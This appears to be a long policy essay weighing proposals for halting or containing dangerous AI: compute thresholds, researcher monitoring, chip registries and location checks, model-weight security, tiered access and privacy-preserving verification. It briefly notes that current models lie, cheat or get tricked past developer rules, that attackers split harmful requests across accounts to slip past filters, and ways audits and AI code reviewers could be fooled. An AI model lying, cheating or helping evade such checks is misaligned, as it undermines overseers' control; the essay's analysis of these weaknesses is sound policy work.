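The MIRI team does not fully defend its premise about catastrophe, but argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. It cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It also points out that users can trick current models into breaking their developers' rules, and that the models sometimes lie or cheat. This behavior shows that developers do not fully control their current models, but it is much weaker evidence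 that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Anyone who thinks that outcome very unlikely has far less reason to accept the proposed monitoring.

### What the draft agreement would ban and monitor

The draft limits the computing used to train an AI system. Ideally the team would limit what the system can do instead, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Size of training run | Rule |
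|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance; inspectors approve it and may watch it; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

Further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect would also be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. The main limit is quite low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to disclose all its training code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

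A limit on training does little if people can train in secret, so the draft would allow clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team calculates that such a cluster, running efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored band, but reaching the banned one would be impractical.

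Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors, cameras and power meters added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. People could keep using existing AI models.

Governments would first have to find existing chips. Satellite images and electricity use reveal facilities with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the team suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. For smaller clusters, police would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and fake offers to buy or sell chips. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the limit. In an appendix, the team is less optimistic, expecting authorities to register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, clusters of 16 only in the second year, and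 single chips never.

A partial search could leave a serious gap. The team estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the search missed just 1,000 of these and somebody networked them, the chips could reach the banned threshold in about 12 days.

The United States and China would direct the whole system through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The Council would act by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body that tracked chips, checked how people used them and defined the restricted research. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. Abecassis, who wrote the draft with three others,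 presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

A country that suspects another of hiding a project can request a challenge inspection, and the suspect has 24 hours to open the site once the Council approves. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, though a veto would look suspicious. To partly make up for this weakness, both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of checking.

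Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. This would also apply to countries that had never signed. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

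Against small attackers, the halt would mostly stop the danger from growing. The team accepts that governments cannot prevent people from running models whose weights are already public. For example, a criminal group could keep a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and train it further for up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. But the halt would deny the group a more capable successor.

### Why the halt covers research as well as chips

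AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing. If governments capped training at 10^24 FLOP but left researchers alone, models trained within the cap would keep getting better. Toner's distinction between targets helps explain why MIRI takes this so seriously. Superintelligence is a fixed level of capability, though nobody has reached it yet, so every improvement in method brings it within reach of smaller projects. Based on past trends, MIRI's team expects the computing needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year.

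Sudden advances are especially worrying because they may come with little warning. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach might need far less computing than current methods. The team sees room for large gains because people learn from much less data than current models need.

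The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on spreading training across many small sites, because that would help people avoid inspectors. It would restrict work on better AI chips too, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The rest would be illegal, and so would funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could go on. The team hopes the restrictions will do little damage outside AI but concedes that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

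Its main argument for restricting research resembles an argument for privacy. If research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The team doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. It would rather watch a limited number of researchers now than have to choose later between inspecting everyone's computer and giving up.

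This is the strongest reason anyone has given for monitoring researchers, but it works only if the research ban holds. If enough forbidden work continues in secret, governments will still face the same choice despite the monitoring.

### How many people the monitoring would cover

The number of researchers depends on who counts as one. The team's rough estimates, based on sources such as author lists and company headcounts, differ by a factor of many thousands.

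| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the number of people worth monitoring between thousands and tens of millions, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, argues that the number is limited because few people have the skills to advance the frontier. This is plausible for research that builds on today's methods. It is less reassuring about a new approach, which Scher and colleagues think a few people with ordinary hardware might develop. Those people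 might never have worked for an AI company or attended one of its conferences.

Scher expects the law itself to stop most of the forbidden work. Researchers would face possible prison sentences and social stigma, and investors would withdraw their money. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

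Even if he is right, the ban might delay progress less than the figure suggests. If progress is proportional to effort, one year of progress at the old rate would take between ten and a hundred years. But researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, so the last 90% of the effort may contribute much less than 90% of the progress. If progress rises with the square root of effort, the same advance would take only about three to ten years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the difference matters a great deal for a halt that might have to last decades.

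### Scher's 28 ways to check compliance

Scher designed his catalogue with three kinds of violator in mind: secret government projects, known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. He divides 28 mechanisms into four groups by what they target, then ranks those in each group by priority, weighing their costs, including lost privacy, against their benefits. The table instead sorts the main mechanisms by intrusiveness, an ordering that is a matter of judgement and not Scher's own.

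| Target | Number | Less intrusive | More intrusive | Most intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels; public statements by leaders | Interviews; lie detectors; search warrants | Stings; communications intelligence |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Training for researchers; signed statements; record-keeping | Automated code review; resident auditors; review of plans and papers | Employee-monitoring software; controlled workplaces |
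| Declared chips | 5 | Measuring power and memory use | Reviewing training code and data; allowing only approved models | Scanning what users ask and what models answer |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies | Keeping algorithms and data secret | Banning models that can do AI research |

**Covert projects.** Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblower schemes are also among the least invasive measures, because they rely on insiders who choose to come forward. He would let people report anonymously, pay them and offer asylum to their families. He models the payments on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion. Such a scheme should work well against a large government laboratory,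 where many people know the secret, but would do little against a researcher who works alone.

Interviews put individual researchers under suspicion, so Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. He would also fund better lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown that existing ones are reliable for screening. Screening errors are a bigger problem when offenders are rare. Suppose ten researchers out of 50,000 are breaking the rules, and a test catches 90% of offenders but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag nine offenders and about 2,500 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but in this example investigators would have to clear almost 280 people for each offender they found.

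Search warrants would let inspectors go through a suspect's property, files and computers, perhaps with approval from an international judge. In a sting, officers would pretend to recruit for a secret project, or offer to rent chips for one, and see who accepted.

Communications intelligence is the most far-reaching measure. Spy agencies would intercept messages and look for suspicious chip rentals or hiring. This is ordinary espionage when the targets are known suspects, but Scher also wants agencies to search for projects that nobody yet suspects, which would mean looking beyond the people already on a list. His estimate of tens of thousands covers researchers whose skills make them worth monitoring, but agencies could examine the messages or payments of many more people. He also warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips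 and has no other conspicuous physical input.

Companies whose legal work resembles banned work would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. The mildest measures include explaining the rules to researchers and requiring several employees from different divisions to sign a statement that the company is doing no banned work. Scher admits that such statements would not stop a highly competent adversary.

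Automated code review would go further. An AI would read an organisation's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations to human inspectors, which could keep trade secrets private. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the review happened every time and that nobody had fooled the AI or set it up to miss violations. An older solution is to use resident auditors, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

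Researchers might also have to register their plans and submit results for review before publication. Under the most intrusive measures, they would work on devices that recorded their activity for outside inspectors, possibly in secure rooms where personal phones were banned and the employer logged their network use, entries and exits. Many companies and government agencies already monitor staff in some of these ways, but Scher points out that giving external inspectors oversight of the software would be new.

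**Declared chips.** An authority can learn something about what chips are doing from their power and memory use, without reading any data. Scher considers code review for training runs on monitored clusters especially valuable. Researchers working in secret might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors there could spot an unfamiliar method.

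The most far-reaching measure in this group is to scan all user prompts and model outputs for forbidden research. This would affect everyone who uses a model on the monitored chips, including people with no connection to AI research. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, so adding another category would be easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered nearly all the relevant chips would be much harder.

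**The spread of models and methods.** Under the last three mechanisms, governments would stop developers from building models that can do AI research, keep such models from spreading, and protect existing algorithms and data from leaks. Scher expects secrecy about algorithms to delay a covert project at first, but notes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

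Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also apply the rules badly and damage harmless work. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a human, which would reduce how much officials learn about innocent people. But a government could still use the same software to look for dissidents. Scher leaves the design of safeguards to future work.

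### When AI systems do the research

Keeping a list of human researchers makes sense only while AI research depends on them. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. For now, a secret project generally needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it would need only chips and a copy of a sufficiently capable model. Interviews and whistleblowers would then be much less useful, because a project might involve only two or three people.

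AI systems are also easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Scher finds one advantage for inspectors, since intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than doing the same to people. In practice the two are hard to separate, because monitoring what a model does for a customer also means monitoring the customer.

The most direct response would be to prevent anyone from training a model that can do AI research. Scher suggests possible rules, such as limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. But testers cannot currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe. Another response would be to build chips that run only models on an approved list. The closest precedent is copy-protection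 software for films and music, which Scher says has a poor track record.

MIRI's team uses this problem to argue for an early halt. Its plan focuses on preventing new training, which is easier to check than what people do with existing models. Once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous just to run, governments must also control its use, which the team accepts would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 the team thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. By June 2026 Scher thought a future agreement would probably have to address automated research from the start.

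That makes the plan's timing a serious weakness. The team believed its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but admitted that governments lacked the political will. If governments act only after AI systems can do most of the research, they will need considerably more surveillance than the original draft describes and may still fail to find secret projects.

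### Aguirre's alternative: limits built into the chips

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) also wants to prevent superintelligence, but thinks governments can do so without "privacy-shattering surveillance". He proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and an AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Chip makers would build the enforcement into their products. The chips in any cluster capable of more than 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would stop computing unless a remote authority regularly renewed their permission.

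The authority could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. The system could also require several parties to approve each permission, so that none could control the chips alone. Aguirre says that the authority would need only measurements of computing activity, not direct access to data or models, and that a handful of large companies could make the scheme work.

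Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware a first version needs. But MIRI's team thinks owners could probably get round the security on current chips and that robust mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, so it wants inspectors inside data centres in the meantime.

Aguirre does not propose monitoring researchers, so his plan is more vulnerable than MIRI's to improvements in algorithms. He acknowledges that such improvements could force the authority to lower the cap or make computing limits largely irrelevant. Faster chips would also bring smaller clusters under control, and eventually perhaps single chips. He also concedes that the scheme would give governments a lot of control over how people use computing power. His plan is much gentler than MIRI's at first, but he offers no assurance that it would stay that way.

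The caps would also do little to stop terrorists, because a model trained with far less than 10^27 FLOP might still help someone make a pathogen. Aguirre relies on other rules for such dangers, including developer liability and licensing. He suggests stricter licensing for an AI with expert knowledge of virology, even if it can do nothing else.

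## The case for watching chips, model weights and access, and not people

The plans from MIRI's team and Aguirre aim to stop superintelligence and would do little about a terrorist who wants help making a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues start with that threat. The nonproliferation part of their strategy has three branches. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Information security protects model weights and research secrets. AI safeguards stop people from misusing the models that companies offer to customers. None of the three requires officials to search homes or private computers.

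### Guarding suppliers instead of finding attackers

Watching chips, model weights and access is attractive because small attackers almost never build what they use. A terrorist cell cannot train a frontier model, so it has to get one from the few suppliers that can. If none of them lets a dangerous model out, keeping it from terrorists doesn't require knowing who they are.

This makes reliability much easier to achieve. To have a 90% chance of stopping 1,000 independent attackers, an authority could miss only about one attempt in 9,500. Suppose instead that ten developers hold all the dangerous models and each has a 1% chance per year of losing or publishing one. (These figures are invented too.) A well-run company might plausibly keep its risk that low, and the chance that no model gets out in a year would then be about 90%. But over five years that chance falls to about 60%, and it falls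 to zero if even one developer publishes its weights on purpose.

An authority can find these developers through their chips. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that large data centres hold most of the chips that frontier models need, and that leading developers spend far more on computing than on researchers or data. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and infer that chip controls substantially limit what rogue actors can do. The correlation is a good reason to expect the strongest new models to come from large clusters, but it isn't enough to support that inference. A group with a few chips can run a strong model that somebody else trained, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

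The historical precedent is more persuasive. Governments have long controlled exports of uranium, chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens. They measure nuclear shipments before and after transit, and allies warn each other about suspicious activity. Hendrycks and colleagues believe these controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and most people have never noticed them. Rivals have cooperated too. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped contain Russia's unsecured uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would have gained from losing track of them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its AI chips for the same reason.

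The tools that the position relies on collect different information and miss different people:

| Tool | What it records | About whom | Who sees it | Small actors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Serial numbers, owners, sites, resales | Buyers and resellers of AI chips | Chip makers and export officials | Owners of gaming chips or of unregistered older chips |
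| Customer checks by cloud companies | Ownership, headquarters, amount of computing | Companies that rent many chips | Cloud companies, their suppliers and export officials | Small renters and convincing front companies |
| Security for model weights | Staff backgrounds, access to files | Employees of AI developers | Employers, sometimes security agencies | Anyone who downloads published weights |
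| Identity checks and tiered access | Identity, intended use, requests and answers | Users of hosted models | The developer | Anyone with an equally capable model from elsewhere |

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry records who owns each chip and where it should be. Under the licensing scheme Hendrycks and colleagues propose, companies with a good record might not need individual licences as long as they told officials about every resale and move. Officials would also verify the disposal of any chip that its owner declared broken or obsolete, to keep it off the black market.

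A location check tests whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. A typical design, like Aguirre's scheme, times the chip's reply to a signal. A server at a known site sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

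The firmware Hendrycks and colleagues propose could also require chips to get regular permission to keep working, as in Aguirre's plan. It could let them connect only to other chips on an approved list, or stop them from training models without permission. These features would make a smuggled chip less useful, but they would also give whoever issued the permissions power over legitimate owners.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has a simpler system called Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's position from network delays and data the chip reports about itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from all of them. By 1 December 2026, Nvidia had announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting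 out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia would use the tool to confirm chips' identities and locations during US government inspections, and would also make physical checks after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which only matches the low end of MIRI's estimate of how many H100s have been smuggled into China. Software the owner installs is also better at checking an honest customer's inventory than at catching a customer who wants to fake it.

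The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips that leave the United States. Its supporters want to stop smuggling to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says they were responding to a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version does not require chips to report their location, since inspections of facilities or statements from companies could also satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

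In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds further weaknesses in the committee's text. Audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment first. The Commerce Department would have a year to introduce basic checks, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger checks might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passed. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording supports these points.

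The chip industry questions whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Fleet Intelligence suggests that Foster is right about basic location checks, though making them hard to cheat is a separate problem.

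The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from House leaders of both parties for putting chip restrictions in the final text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

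Even in its strongest form, the law would apply only to chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. A group that bought its chips in Ohio and kept them there would not have to report anything.

Prices suggest that existing controls make chips harder to get in China. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 on the international market but reportedly fetched about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Paying nearly five times as much is a serious handicap for a company that needs thousands of racks. A small group may need only part of one rack, and it pays the normal price if it operates in a country where the chips are legal.

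Whistleblowers could help against large smugglers. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines their reports lead to. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites the bill's sponsor's office as claiming that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. Like the schemes Scher recommends, the bill would do little against somebody who buys eight chips for a basement and tells nobody.

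### Customer checks by cloud companies

Anyone who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them in South-East Asian data centres. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules.

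A new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. A data centre that takes on such a customer after delivery must get permission too, and one that already had such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence.

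To show that they did not know of a forbidden use, suppliers must keep records of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including who owns its customers directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier counts as having known, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries where smuggling is a particular concern, including Malaysia and Singapore. American-owned buyers there are exempt, but sellers must send BIS monthly reports on those deals. The reports include the parties and their parent companies, the product, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). All of this information is about businesses, and most people who use a cloud service will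 never come across it.

The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency MIRI's team assumes, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, and the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3 in about seven weeks. A less efficient operator might need several times as long. The rule therefore makes frontier training harder, but substantial projects remain possible.

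A check based on where a customer's owners have their headquarters would also do little against terrorists at any threshold, because it doesn't cover what the customer plans to do. A terrorist cell could set up a company in Portugal and rent thousands of chips without triggering it. Checks aimed at small actors would have to cover the purpose of the work and much smaller rentals. Each reduction in the threshold would bring in more students, start-ups and university laboratories, while an attacker could easily lie about the purpose. Banks face a similar difficulty when they look for money launderers. A cloud company has few ways to test a customer's stated purpose without looking at what the customer is doing, which goes beyond checking business records.

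The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the summer of 2026 Nvidia's sales staff told foreign cloud companies that future deals would require them to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. Nvidia has also cut the number of approved chip buyers in Asia by more than half. This is good evidence that chips are a chokepoint, since one supplier's instruction can change whom cloud providers around the world serve, even without a law.

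### Security for model weights

Protecting weights does involve watching people, but only those who work for AI developers. MIRI's team estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Monitoring these employees is much easier to justify than monitoring the public, because they chose jobs with access to something dangerous, like people who work with pathogens or nuclear material, and they can leave.

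Hendrycks and colleagues recommend many mundane precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in, locking unattended screens and closing the blinds during internal presentations. They also suggest that a company could announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it had, to make thieves hesitate to use stolen weights. The more intrusive measures would need the government's help. Officials could test companies' defences, pass on intelligence about hackers' methods and relax the anti-discrimination laws that limit background checks.

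Such precautions could plausibly keep a terrorist group out. A motivated insider is harder to stop, because one person with legitimate access could publish the weights in an afternoon and nobody could take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists would have them too.

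American export law currently gives this branch of the strategy little support. The November rule also removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. The government now tracks chips much more closely than the models trained on them, even though the models are what a small attacker needs.

### Identity checks and tiers of access

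If the weights stay secret, an attacker has to use the model through its developer, which can see who is making a request and why. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping strict safeguards on new anonymous accounts and lifting them for verified business customers. A virologist could use the model for work on dangerous pathogens after proving a legitimate need, and the developer could cut off anyone who tried to bypass the safeguards.

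Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the government test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They are wary of licensing AI developers, since good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage if somebody uses their model to cause a disaster. This would give companies a reason to improve without requiring officials to approve each product, though the threat of a lawsuit is weaker if the damages would exceed the company's assets.

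In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced tiered access to AI for hacking, before the US government started deciding who could use particular models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so it needed to know little about individuals. OpenAI's Daybreak also admits individual security researchers, though only a small group can use GPT-6 Cyber. Admitting individuals is fairer to independent researchers, who find many flaws, but it means collecting more personal information and giving impostors more chances to get in.

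These schemes are the best real evidence for the position. Anthropic's restrictions gave trusted defenders a head start of about five months, and no official had to search anyone's computer. The head start ended when Z.ai, which neither Anthropic nor the US government controlled, published GLM-5.3.

The promise not to watch people is weakest for hosted models. A filter that catches a terrorist's request has to read everyone else's requests too, including questions about illness, money or a failing marriage. Software does most of this reading, and the records stay with a company that the user chose to deal with. But filtering collects more intimate information, about more people, than any other tool this position relies on. Filters can also miss a patient attacker who divides a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and spreads them over several accounts. Identity checks make the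 extra accounts harder to open, but they also link every conversation to a name.

### Checking what chips do without reading the data

Registries and location checks cannot show whether a cluster is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. An inspector could find out by reading the code and data, but companies would fear for their trade secrets and governments for their military secrets. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to let the inspector reliably answer one narrow question without learning anything else.

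Most designs rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or, in practice, find another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over a hash today and show later that it has not altered the file, while keeping the file private.

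Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early version for large training runs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Authorities monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of unknown chips.
2. While a chip is working, its firmware occasionally saves a hash of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model.
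4. Inspectors choose some chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer to show which training run each one came from.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, software repeats randomly chosen stretches of that run. If the record is genuine, training from one saved copy should produce the next.
6. The software checks the record against the rules, for example a limit on total FLOP, and tells the inspectors only whether the run complied.

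A developer could not easily hide a forbidden training run behind a false record, because the training described in that record would have to produce the same weights that the chips actually held.

Inspecting a random sample of chips is a practical way to detect large secret projects, but not small ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret run, and each of those 1,000 stores a hash that would reveal the run. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run used only eight chips, they would need to examine about 31,000 for the same chance.

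The fifth step is technically difficult because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so inspectors must accept small mismatches, and a cheat might be able to hide something within that tolerance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on any single device. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, covering the use of models as well as their training, and a cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. One layer consists of security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which could help when one country does not trust chips that another has designed. The other three depend on personnel, through such means as whistleblower programmes, so even a proposal designed around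 confidential technical checks still relies partly on people.

Hardware-enabled guarantees would enforce the rules automatically as well as check compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each AI chip with a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that monitors how the owner uses the chip. The processor could block a forbidden training run, or certify a permitted one, without sending the owner's data to anyone. All sides could inspect its design and update the rules later. Toner says she is intrigued by this work but has not studied it closely enough to judge it.

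Much of this does not exist yet. Current chips such as the H100 have some of the needed features, including protected areas that keep a customer's data secret from the cloud company. Those features mainly protect an owner from outsiders, whereas verification has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and years to attack it. Engineers would also have to build the shared computer for repeating training runs and persuade rival governments that neither side had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built or stress-tested many of the technologies they describe, and that the system would need guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power.

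### What these tools cannot see

Governments have so far aimed almost all their chip measures at China. The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling to rival states, and the cloud rule depends on the nationality of a customer's owners. The verification proposals concern large clusters. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of high-end chips, and Shavit deliberately excludes consumer devices. Toner therefore thinks chip firmware might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, after much more technical work, but is pessimistic about using it against terrorists.

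Monitoring chips, model weights and access depends on inspecting transactions with chip makers, cloud companies or AI developers. A criminal group that downloads GLM-5.3 can carry out its project with hardly any such transactions. It can rent a few chips for a few hours, far below any reporting threshold, or use a smaller version on its own machine without renting any.

For the most dangerous case, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of AI models with expert-level virology skills. If every developer capable of building such a model obeyed the ban, a small group would again have to go to a supplier that could refuse. But the ban would have to take effect before the first release and hold in every country with such a developer.

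## The case for delay, adaptation and stronger defenders instead

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models could hold for long. They would use the time before dangerous capabilities spread to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

### Toner's case against permanent denial

Writing in 2025, Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind denial. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep such AI out of circulation indefinitely.

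Her objection is based on the falling cost of any fixed capability. Like the inspectors in her uranium comparison, regulators have to search more and more places and become less likely to find what they are looking for. The public therefore gives up more privacy each year for less protection. MIRI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to keep the same model out of reach, a rule on clusters of 16 H100-equivalents would have to cover clusters of about five after one year, and single chips within three.

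Many supporters of open-weight AI conclude that denial would be draconian and would not work, so it should not happen, and they stop there. Toner thinks this does nothing about the danger. If AI that could cause a catastrophe is coming and nobody can contain it for long, people need another way to reduce the harm.

### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes treating the adaptation buffer as a deadline. While only a few companies have a capability, everyone can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their defences, building the newest AI into widely used security products, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective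 equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. She is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as a sketch. Most of the measures do not require defenders to have better AI than attackers.

The buffer can be written as a sum. If people foresee a capability F months before it appears, it then stays scarce for L months, and deliberate restrictions add another D months, defenders have F + L + D months to prepare. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace their most vulnerable systems, and a capability normally spreads five months after it appears. Forecasting and restrictions then have to supply the other 19. (The 24 is invented.)

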